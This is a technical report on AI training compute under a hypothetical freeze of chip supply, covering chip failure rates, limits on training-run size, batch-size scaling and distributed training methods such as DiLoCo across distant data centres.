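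If the trend has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use about 4 or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware for this exists. At 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days using 16-bit numbers, or 5.6 × 10²⁷ using 8-bit ones. But nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them has used that much computation on a single model. The growth of their fleets is only indirect evidence, because a company can quadruple its computing power and use most of the increase for customers and experiments. If the largest run so far were 10²⁷ FLOP, the same stock of chips would leave four or five times as much room for growth as the trend implies.

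### A young stock

About 62% of the stock in September 2026 was less than a year old, counting from the date of sale. Sales data in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents by September 2024, so only 12% was more than two years old. Chips sold before 2024 made up about 4%, so companies could scrap all of them and lose little total computing speed.

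This also means that failures normally matter little, because new deliveries far outnumber them. After a cutoff, failures would accumulate. Most of the installed chips' working life would still be ahead of them at the start, but nearly two-thirds of the chips would grow old at the same time.

### How often accelerators fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) contains the best-known failure data from a frontier training run. It reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each of these 220 faults hit a different chip, 1.3% of the cluster's chips had a fault in 54 days, a rate of about 9% a year.

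That is probably higher than the rate at which chips fail permanently. Meta recorded faults that stopped the run, and technicians can fix some of those by restarting a server or reseating a part. New hardware also tends to fail more in its first months because of defects the factory missed. On the other hand, 54 days is too short to show any wear.

Operating conditions seem to matter a great deal. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024) covers 11 months of operation at two Meta clusters of the older A100 chip. One cluster had 6.5 hardware failures per thousand days of server operation and the other had 2.3. These figures include failures of network cards, cables and other parts as well as the accelerators, so they cannot be used to calculate how often chips fail permanently.

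The longest careful record of GPU lifetimes comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs and ran for almost seven years. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), Ostrouchov and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that GPUs in hotter positions failed sooner. The laboratory had to rework the GPUs or their mountings three times. A large fleet can therefore last for most of a decade, but only with major repairs.

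However, Titan's chips used far less power than today's. Servers need about 1,300 watts for each H100 and over 1,800 for each Blackwell chip, according to Epoch AI's documentation. The oldest H100s are only about four years old and the oldest Blackwells about two, so nobody yet knows how either generation behaves in its sixth or seventh year.

### Working life and accounting life

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's AI chips typically last three to six years. The range is wide partly because a chip may be retired either when it breaks or when it becomes so slow compared with newer models that it no longer earns enough to cover the cost of its electricity and space.

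Investors have argued mainly about how long servers remain worth using. A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the server's expected life, so assuming a longer life makes each year's profit look higher. Microsoft and Alphabet assume six years for their servers, and Meta assumes five and a half. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years would be realistic, and that the large technology companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

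The companies reply that old chips are still earning money. Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, said in 2025 that TPUs seven and eight years old were in full use. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said its A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, were also in full use. Both had an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports them. Microsoft's cloud rented out the Nvidia K80, a chip from 2014, until 2023. Rental prices for GPUs rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which would be strange if chips were losing their value within two or three years.

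Most of this dispute would not apply to a frozen stock of chips, because Burry's case depends on Nvidia releasing a much better chip every year or so. If no better chip arrived, an H100 would stay worth running for as long as it worked, and its price would probably rise. Owners would then have more reason to repair chips that they would now throw away. The accounting lives are therefore best read as a lower limit on how long chips would stay in use after a cutoff, provided they do not physically wear out first.

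### Spare parts and repair

Many failures in a data centre do not involve the accelerator. Fans, pumps, power supplies, cables and optical transceivers all break, and manufacturers can make most of them without leading-edge factories. But the main processors in AI servers and the chips in the fastest network switches also come from advanced processes, so a cutoff would stop supplies of those too.

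Accelerators are almost impossible to repair, because advanced packaging bonds the logic dies and memory stacks so tightly that one bad memory stack normally means replacing the whole unit. A third of the 220 chip faults in Meta's Llama run were in the memory. Once spares ran out, technicians would have to take working accelerators from servers that had failed for other reasons. This would work best in fleets with many identical machines. It would help less if Nvidia's Blackwell racks ran short of the parts that connect their 72 GPUs, since every rack needs those parts.

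Owners could also slow the losses by running chips cooler and at lower power. This would make the chips somewhat slower, so owners would give up some computing power now to keep more of it later.

### Five years of decay

Suppose that a cutoff left 42 million H100-equivalents and that all of them were eventually installed. A loss of 9% a year would match Meta's fault rate if every fault destroyed a chip. A loss of 3% would match it if technicians saved two chips out of three. After t years, the remaining stock is

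**stock = 42 million × (1 − annual loss rate)^t**

| Years after cutoff | 3% lost a year | 9% lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.7 million | 38.2 million |
| 2 | 39.5 million | 34.8 million |
| 3 | 38.3 million | 31.7 million |
| 4 | 37.2 million | 28.8 million |
| 5 | 36.1 million | 26.2 million |

After five years, 86% of the chips would remain at the lower loss rate and 62% at the higher one. Even the larger loss is small compared with the growth the cutoff would prevent. If training runs had been growing 5× a year, losing 38% of the chips would undo less than four months of that growth.

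The formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, which is doubtful beyond the first few years. If instead every chip stopped working exactly six years after its sale, only 12% of the stock would be gone four years after the cutoff. After five years the loss would be 38%, about the same as with a 9% annual failure rate, but by the end of the sixth year no chips would be left. Real failures would be spread over a much longer period. Still, anyone planning to train on the frozen stock for two or three years could rely on most of the chips, while a plan for seven or eight years would depend on how well H100s and Blackwells age and how many their owners could repair.

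## How large can a training run get before moving data slows it down?

With 2024 hardware, a three-month training run could use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before its chips began to lose much of their time waiting for data. That is only four or five times the estimated size of the largest runs of late 2026. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives this limit from a theoretical model, and the result depends heavily on how much text an AI model can usefully process at once. Later measurements support faster growth in that amount than the paper assumes, which would raise the limit about a hundredfold.

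### Why the chips must exchange data

At each step of training, the model processes a batch of text, usually millions of tokens (word fragments). The text passes through the model's layers, each of which multiplies its input by large matrices of parameters. A backward pass through the same layers then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Finally, a rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the parameters. Each layer needs the previous layer's output, and each step needs the previous step's parameters, so chips that share the work must constantly exchange results.

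Developers have four ways of dividing that work:

| Method | What each chip or group of chips handles | What they send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Gradients | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each matrix | Partial results | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Outputs of the last layer in the group | Each time text moves to the next group |
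| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts" | Inputs and outputs of the experts | In every layer that has experts |

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. The groups must combine their gradients at every step, which requires each group to receive about two numbers per parameter. Tensor parallelism needs much more frequent exchanges, so developers usually keep it inside a server, where Nvidia's NVLink connections are much faster than the network between servers.

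Pipeline parallelism sends little data, but chips at the end of the pipeline have nothing to do until the first text arrives. Developers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces and feed them in one after another. With p groups of layers and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for this share of the time:

**idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)**

With 8 groups, chips are idle 47% of the time when there are 8 pieces and 10% of the time when there are 64. Better schedules can remove nearly all the idle time, but they still need about twice as many pieces as groups.

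Expert parallelism applies only to sparse models, also called mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many blocks of parameters, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them.

Large runs combine several methods of parallelism because each method creates more data traffic the more it is used, while combining methods multiplies the number of chips a run can use. For example, the model Falcon-180B was trained on 4,096 GPUs using 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism (64 × 8 × 8), according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

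Data also has to move inside each chip. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. Multiplying larger matrices takes more calculations per byte moved. For square matrices with sides much below 900 numbers, the calculations take less time than moving the data, so the H100 has to wait for its memory.

### Where utilisation starts to fall

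By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much training text, so training compute rises a hundredfold. If the batch stays the same size, the run has ten times as many steps. To finish in the same three months, the developer needs a hundred times as many chips, and each chip does only a tenth as much arithmetic per step. The arithmetic per chip shrinks faster than the data each chip has to exchange, so eventually the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

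Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how large a training run on Nvidia's chips can get before moving data slows it down, searching for the best combination of methods at each size. They set the limit where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s training a model without mixture-of-experts layers, the limit was about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a three-month run of that size needs about 8.6 million H100s, nearly eight times the computing power of Colossus 2.

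A run can still grow past the point where moving data slows it down, but less efficiently. By one rough estimate, utilisation then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do about five times as much work. The owners of a frozen stock of chips might accept that if they wanted one very large model badly enough.

The simulation omits chip failures and some of the data movement in real models, so its estimate is optimistic for the hardware and batch sizes it assumes. Its inputs are also uncertain. In the simplified formula behind it, the limit grows with the square of batch size and of training time, so a threefold error in either changes the estimate ninefold.

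### The latency limit

More chips and cables can make up for low bandwidth, but not for latency, the minimum time an operation takes however little data it involves. The latency limit follows from a short calculation:

1. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, that takes 20N / B steps.
2. If the whole run lasts a time T, each step can take at most T × B / (20N).
3. In the simplified model, each layer needs two matrix multiplications in sequence on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. With L layers and a latency of t per multiplication, a step takes at least 4 × L × t.
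4. That minimum must fit into the time available, so 4 × L × t ≤ T × B / (20N).

Rearranging gives the largest possible model:

**N ≤ (T × B) / (80 × L × t)**

Epoch AI assumes a three-month run, a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. About half of the latency is the minimum time for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and the rest allows for the network. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take nearly two billion steps, each lasting just over four milliseconds. Training compute is about 6 × N × 20N, where N is the number of parameters, so the limit is around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding chips cannot raise it.

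In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated a limit of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. It allowed nine months for training and started from batches of 60 million tokens, both of which raise the limit. But it assumed much longer delays, because messages in a very large cluster pass through several layers of switches. These differences partly cancel out, so the two analyses give similar answers.

### Critical batch size

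A larger batch would relax both limits, because the run would need fewer steps and each step would contain more work to divide among the chips. But the benefit runs out at roughly the critical batch size. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction for the update, and more text makes it more accurate. Once the estimate is good, further text adds little.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula:

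**tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)**

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. At four times that batch size, it needs five times the minimum tokens and 1.25 times the minimum steps. The developer would use 2.5 times as much compute to cut the number of steps by less than 40%.

The size of the largest efficient run therefore depends on how quickly the critical batch size grows as runs get larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph based their main estimate on a theory that the critical batch size rises as the model's loss approaches its minimum. At about the same time, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues measured faster growth, and researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported faster growth still. The table shows how far each assumption moves the point where utilisation falls.

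| Source of the batch-size assumption | Increase in batch size for a run ten times as large | Efficient limit for H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate | 1.5× | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.7× | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 2.1× | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The small differences in the middle column compound over many tenfold increases. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered the last row rather optimistic, and many of the models behind it had been trained on more text than recommended under the usual rule.

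### Newer measurements

Research since 2024 has mostly supported the middle row. Zhang's team found that the critical batch size grows as the 0.47th power of the amount of training text. Bergsma and colleagues used a different training setup and defined the critical size differently, but got similar exponents of 0.46 from their smaller runs and about 0.5 when they included the larger ones. They also found that the critical size depends on the amount of text and not directly on loss, contrary to the theory behind the 2 × 10²⁸ estimate. However, their largest models had only a few billion parameters, so applying the curve to frontier runs is a long extrapolation.

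A related quantity, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text, is less settled. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) fitted one formula to 246 training runs and found an exponent of 0.57, while Bergsma's team had found 0.38.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical batch size rises during training, so developers can start with small batches and enlarge them later.

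Most of these measurements used AdamW, for years the standard optimiser. A newer one, Muon, seems to work better with large batches. It adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, while AdamW scales the adjustment of every parameter separately. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), by the company Essential AI, compared the two on models of up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW always needed more text than Muon to reach the same loss, and the gap did not shrink in percentage terms as batches grew.

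*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) tested batches of up to 100 million tokens. Muon and another new optimiser, SOAP, still trained well at that size, while AdamW got worse. The benchmark results were less clear. When the team increased Muon's batch from 25 to 75 million tokens, one model's coding average barely changed, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, fell from 58.2% to 55.6%. The experiments used only about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of today's largest runs.

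*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) gives some contrary evidence. In its tests on a model with 320 million parameters, Muon's advantage narrowed at the largest batches.

Developers have adopted Muon anyway. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with Muon on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a constant batch of 100.6 million tokens for a run on 45 trillion. Zhang's formula gives critical batch sizes of only about 40 and 46 million tokens for those amounts of text. DeepSeek may have accepted some waste to train faster, so its choices do not prove that the critical batch size is larger than the formula predicts. Still, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP looks too low, because it assumes a batch of only about 27 million tokens and DeepSeek has used more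 than three times that in much smaller runs. Reaching 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would take batches of around 340 million tokens, well beyond anything in these experiments.

### Sparse models and reinforcement learning

The DeepSeek models are sparse, which makes large batches easier to use. If the router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes an average of about 3% of the batch. Khona and colleagues point out that most of the model's parameters therefore train on fairly small batches, even when the full batch is huge. Only the shared parameters have to train on the full batch.

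On the other hand, sparsity divides the work into smaller pieces. In the simplified formula, it raises the limit only if the usable batch grows faster than the square root of the sparsity factor. When each token uses one expert, that factor is the number of experts per layer. In the full simulation, the limit for H100s was 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for sparse models, 3.5 times the limit for models without experts. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that each token goes to a single expert and that all experts are equally busy. Current models often use six or eight experts per token, which increases traffic, and an overloaded expert delays the others.

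Reinforcement learning fits the simulation less well. The model generates answers, which the optimiser then uses to update the model's parameters. Separate groups of chips can generate answers independently, exchanging little except finished text and occasional copies of the updated parameters. Generating answers needs far less communication than pretraining, so it could use chips with poor connections to one another.

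But writing answers is slow, because a model produces each token only after the one before it. At 100 tokens per second, a 100,000-token answer takes nearly 17 minutes. A three-month run that waited for such an answer before every update would make fewer than 8,000 updates. Developers can avoid most of the waiting by training the model on answers from a slightly older version of itself, though the answers are less useful if that version is too old. For reinforcement learning, the time needed to write an answer may therefore matter more than the speed of the network.

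### What a cutoff would change

A cutoff would largely stop improvements in the connections between chips, because the fastest network switches also need leading-edge chips. That would rule out some large gains. In the simulation, connecting all H100s at NVLink speed raised the efficient limit to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and also cutting all latencies to a tenth raised it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Newer chips do not automatically raise the limit. In the simulation, the limit was 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the older A100, slightly higher than for the H100. A server with eight H100s does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic as one with eight A100s, but its network and memory are only about twice as fast, so moving data starts to slow it down in smaller training runs. A developer would still prefer H100s, because matching their compute in the same time would take about three times as many A100s. The simulation's basic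 case assumed groups of eight GPUs, but some existing chips are better connected, such as those in Nvidia's Blackwell racks, which link 72.

Software could keep improving after a cutoff, and better optimisers could make larger batches useful. Developers could also train for longer. In the simplified formulas, doubling the length of a run quadruples both limits.

These limits matter only if the stock of chips is large enough to reach them. At 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, all 42 million H100-equivalents could perform about 10²⁹ FLOP in three months. Latency would not slow a run that size, since the latency limit is about 200 times higher. Bandwidth would slow it if usable batches grew as slowly as in the 2 × 10²⁸ estimate, but not if they grew as fast as Zhang's team found.

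Even in the slow case, a longer run would help, because the efficient limit grows with the square of the run's length, while the compute that the stock can deliver grows only in proportion to the length. The two would be equal after about 15 months, at roughly 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This estimate assumes all the chips perform like H100s in one well-connected cluster, but the real stock is spread over many distant sites.

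## Can data centres far apart train one model together?

Data centres hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart can train one model together if their owners either connect them with very fast fibre or use a training method that exchanges data less often. Companies already train across neighbouring sites, and in one published design for 23 distant sites, distance would add an estimated 5% at most to the training time. This matters if the stock of chips is frozen, because even the largest data centre has only 3–4% of the total.

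### A design for 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run using 10 gigawatts of power. The run would use new data centres next to 23 American gas power plants, between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together, the data centres would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. That is roughly 9 million H100-equivalents, or a bit over a fifth of what chip designers had sold by September 2026.

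The sites divide the work by data parallelism, so they must combine their gradients at every step, over a 4,800 km fibre network. The calculation goes as follows:

1. At 30% utilisation, the GPUs perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That would train a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion process each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.
2. For that much text, the curve that Bergsma and colleagues measured implies a critical batch size of about 1.1 billion tokens. The run then has 1.8 million steps, and each lasts just under 5 seconds.
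3. If the exchange of gradients may add at most 5% to each step, it must finish within about 250 milliseconds.
4. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so covering 4,800 km takes 24 milliseconds. Switches along the way add less than one.
5. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. Links of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second carry them in about 190 milliseconds, which brings the total to roughly 220.

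The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, even though each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Burying fibre costs about $53,000 per kilometre and the 120 fibre pairs add $6,700 per kilometre, so the whole route would cost about $290 million. Switches would cost another $120 million. The GPU racks, which are not included in the cost of building the data centres, would cost a further $150 billion.

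The batch size is the most doubtful number in the design. DeepSeek's recent runs used batches of up to about 100 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI assumes. With 100-million-token batches, the run would have 20 million steps of about 0.43 seconds, and the same exchange of gradients would make each step 50% longer. The sites could avoid part of that delay by sending some gradients while still computing others, and more fibre would shorten it further. But the travel time of 24 milliseconds would remain, and that is more than 5% of each 0.43-second step.

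Chip owners could make a large difference with fewer than 23 sites. The five largest data centres of mid-2026 had 3.9 million H100-equivalents in total, about 3.5 times as many as Colossus 2 alone.

### What companies already do

Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since it developed Llama 4. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings and pipeline parallelism between sections of a building, and keeps the methods that need constant exchanges within a single section. As a result, just 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings. This matters because the servers could send three to eight times as much data as the links between buildings can carry.

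The slowest 1% of messages took 85 microseconds or more between buildings, compared with 40 inside one. Light covers 17 km of fibre in 85 microseconds, so these buildings must be close together. Meta now wants to train across regions that may be more than 200 km apart, where the delay can reach several milliseconds. To prepare, it built a test network with spools of up to 500 km of fibre.

Li and colleagues found that the best way to divide the work depends on the model. For models without experts, data parallelism works well over the long links between data centres. For mixture-of-experts models, data parallelism must send gradients for every expert, so traffic grows with the number of experts, and pipeline parallelism between data centres can work better. Epoch AI's design would send gradients for all 72 trillion parameters, though each token uses only 4 trillion, so Epoch AI may not have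 found the most efficient arrangement.

Google has trained across longer distances. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reports that Google used several data centres to train Gemini 1 Ultra. Google has also been expanding a group of sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska. Three of them are about 24 km apart, and a fourth is about 80 km away in Lincoln. Patel and colleagues expected the four sites to have a combined gigawatt of power by 2026.

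In May 2025, Nvidia tested a much longer link by training a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft is connecting its largest AI sites so they can train models together across regions. Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive, said in 2025 that this network could carry up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what each link in Epoch AI's design needs.

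Companies have trained models on 100,000 GPUs spread over short distances and across two sites a long distance apart, but none of these examples combines frontier scale with distances of thousands of kilometres. In each example, one company controlled all the sites, whereas the five largest data centres have five different owners.

### Exchanging data less often

All these runs synchronise their chips, so one chip that is 10% slower than the rest makes the whole run 10% slower. Patel and colleagues describe a run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which utilisation gradually fell from 40% to 30% as more chips slowed down. Distance makes the problem worse, because a signal takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return.

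DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets each site work alone for a while. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a number of steps, often 30 to 100, with an ordinary optimiser. These are the inner steps.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round, and the sites average these changes.
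4. A second optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. This is the outer step. It includes momentum, which means that the model also keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier updates.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and begins the next round.

With 100 inner steps, the sites exchange data a hundredth as often. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Conventional training needed links of 126.5 gigabits per second between sites for the chips to spend half their time computing, while DiLoCo with 100 inner steps needed 2 gigabits per second.

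### What rare exchanges cost

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging their changes gives a less accurate update than the sites would have made together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that this gets worse when each site takes more inner steps between exchanges. Adding sites also makes it worse, partly because each site then works with a smaller and noisier share of the batch.

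To measure the drop in efficiency, Charles and colleagues trained the same models on the same amount of text, with and without DiLoCo, which they ran with 30 inner steps. The last column below converts the change in loss into compute. This conversion uses their finding that loss falls with the 0.095th power of model size, and assumes that compute grows with the square of model size.

| Sites | Model size (parameters) | Change in loss | Extra compute to make up for it |
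|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 million | +3.9% | about 120% |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | +1.1% | about 25% |
| 4 | 10 billion | +0.29% | about 6% |
| 2 | 10 billion | −0.19% | none |

The penalty is much smaller for large models than for tiny ones, which is encouraging for frontier training, but it may not keep shrinking. With four sites, the penalty was 0.18% at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% at 10 billion, although the team did not tune its settings separately for these two sizes.

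DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches than conventional training did, and the best batch size rose with the number of sites. This could ease the limit that batch size places on very large runs.

In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained up to 96 copies of a model with 512 million parameters. With AdamW as the inner optimiser, the loss was 12% higher than in conventional training with AdamW. With SPlus, a newer optimiser, the loss was only 2.1% higher than in conventional training with SPlus. But SPlus does worse than some of its rivals in conventional training, and its loss with 96 copies was 3.9% higher than in the best conventional run in the study. With eight copies, the best result was 0.6% above that run.

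A project that pooled chips would therefore do better with a few large sites than with many small ones. This is practical because fewer than a hundred sites hold more than 40% of the chip stock.

### Training without waiting

In ordinary DiLoCo, every site must still wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush and colleagues at Google removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They divide the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A separate program, the synchroniser, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared copy.

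The team also divides the model into 24 pieces. At every step, the synchroniser collects one piece from the learners, combines their changes, takes an outer step and sends the piece back. It needs only a minimum number of learners (the quorum), which can be as low as one, but it waits a little longer for others if there is time. The learners keep training throughout, and a learner that returns after a long outage copies the latest state from a healthy one. Learners can also use different generations of chips.

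Google trained a model of 12 billion parameters using eight learners in four regions of the United States, according to Douillard (2026) in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. The connections between regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, yet the run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distances. That comparison favours the new method, because a serious conventional run would have had much faster links. A more informative result is that the scattered learners were about as fast as learners in a single data centre.

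The team published speeds for this run but no benchmark scores. Its main quality comparison used a smaller model of 5 billion parameters, which averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% with conventional training.

The method's other advantage is that a broken chip stops only one learner. The figures below show the share of computing time that goes into useful training. They come from a simulation in which each chip fails once a year on average, because Google has not tested this with a million real chips.

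| Simulated method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, whole run stops after a failure | 72% | 27% |
| Conventional, run continues without the affected group | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 8 learners | 98% | 88% |

One failure per chip per year is pessimistic. Meta's Llama 3 run had about one unexpected interruption for every six years of GPU operation. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. Decoupled DiLoCo would still waste less time, but its advantage would be closer to that in the table's first column.

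Decoupled DiLoCo would reduce the capacity that Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model needs on each link from 6 petabits per second to roughly 10 terabits per second. This is because each step would send only one of the 24 pieces, and the transfer could take about as long as the step itself instead of a twentieth of it. A single cable like MAREA could carry 20 times that much. But the model is 6,000 times as large as the one Google trained across four regions, so nobody knows whether training it this way would reduce its quality.

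The sites could also compress their updates. In Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the loss by 0.09%, but sending only 2 bits raised it by 32%. The links would not have to be perfectly reliable either. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 km of fibre and found little harm when sites missed 2% of the rounds, though the network was very small.

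### The open internet

Some groups train models over ordinary internet connections, using chips that many people contribute. The main technical problem is bandwidth, since a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 with conventional data parallelism would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

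DiLoCo made projects such as INTELLECT-1 possible. The company Prime Intellect used it to train this model, which has 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates.

By December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The higher figure is about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20× a year, compared with 5× for frontier runs. Even if both rates had continued, internet training would have needed more than five years to catch up.

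Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips will limit these projects more than bandwidth will, because it expects compression to improve. The largest active network it found, Templar, was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Even that much computing power would deliver only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

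Splitting a training run among participants also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI calculates that going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a centralised one to reach the same result.

A cutoff would slow frontier training, which might let projects that train models over the public internet close some of the gap, but it would also stop their supply of new chips. These projects would add little to the largest possible run in any case, because most accelerators are already in professional data centres, whose owners can connect them far better than the public internet does.

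### Spreading out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites, because each site can generate attempts at a task independently and send back only text. If a site fails, the run loses a few attempts and continues.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines generated attempts over the internet, and a central group of chips used them to update the model. The scattered machines did four times as much computing as the central group. One reason is that the project threw away many attempts and generated more to replace them, because the model learns nothing from comparing attempts at a problem when they all score the same.

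The attempts can come from a version of the model two to five updates old, so sites can keep working while they download the next version. For a large model, this download is the main demand on the network. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take about five minutes to download over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Data centres that are too badly connected for pretraining could still contribute to a frontier run, as long as each has enough memory to hold the model.

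### Power

Companies consider distant sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. No power plant in the United States can produce ten gigawatts, and the country's strongest transmission corridors carry only 6 or 7 over long distances. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said some sites could readily supply one gigawatt but five would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. Some companies shorten the wait by generating their own electricity from gas, but Epoch AI knew of no plans for an AI data centre to generate more than a gigawatt this way.

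A cutoff would remove most of this problem. Chips already running have a power supply, and linking them over a network does not increase the power they need. Gathering them in one place would be almost impossible. At the ratio in Epoch AI's design, all 42 million H100-equivalents would need about 45 gigawatts, and probably more, because older chips use more energy per operation.

A cutoff would even leave spare power. Companies start building data centres long before the chips arrive, so many sites would have buildings, cooling and grid connections but few or no accelerators. Power plants and transmission lines already under construction for these sites would lose their main customer.

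Owners could move chips from small or badly connected sites into some of the empty space. A run would then span fewer sites and lose less efficiency to DiLoCo. At the pace CoreWeave reached in 2025, installing the moved servers would take only weeks or a few months. But moving risks damaging chips that nobody can replace, and older air-cooled servers may not fit in halls with liquid cooling. At large sites with good connections, it would probably be better to leave the chips in place and lose a few per cent of training time.

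### What owners would have to build

Laying fibre would be the largest job after a cutoff, but only for runs that combine gradients at every step. Epoch AI expects permits to be complicated for a network that crosses many states, but does not estimate construction time. A reasonable guess is one to three years for new long-distance routes, and a few months where companies can rent unused fibre already in the ground.

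The switches could be harder to obtain, because the fastest ones contain leading-edge chips. Epoch AI's design uses 240 at each site, or about 5,500 in all. Owners would probably have to take them from existing networks. That looks feasible, since the networks inside the data centres would need at least 29,000 switches of the same capacity to connect all 3.7 million GPUs.

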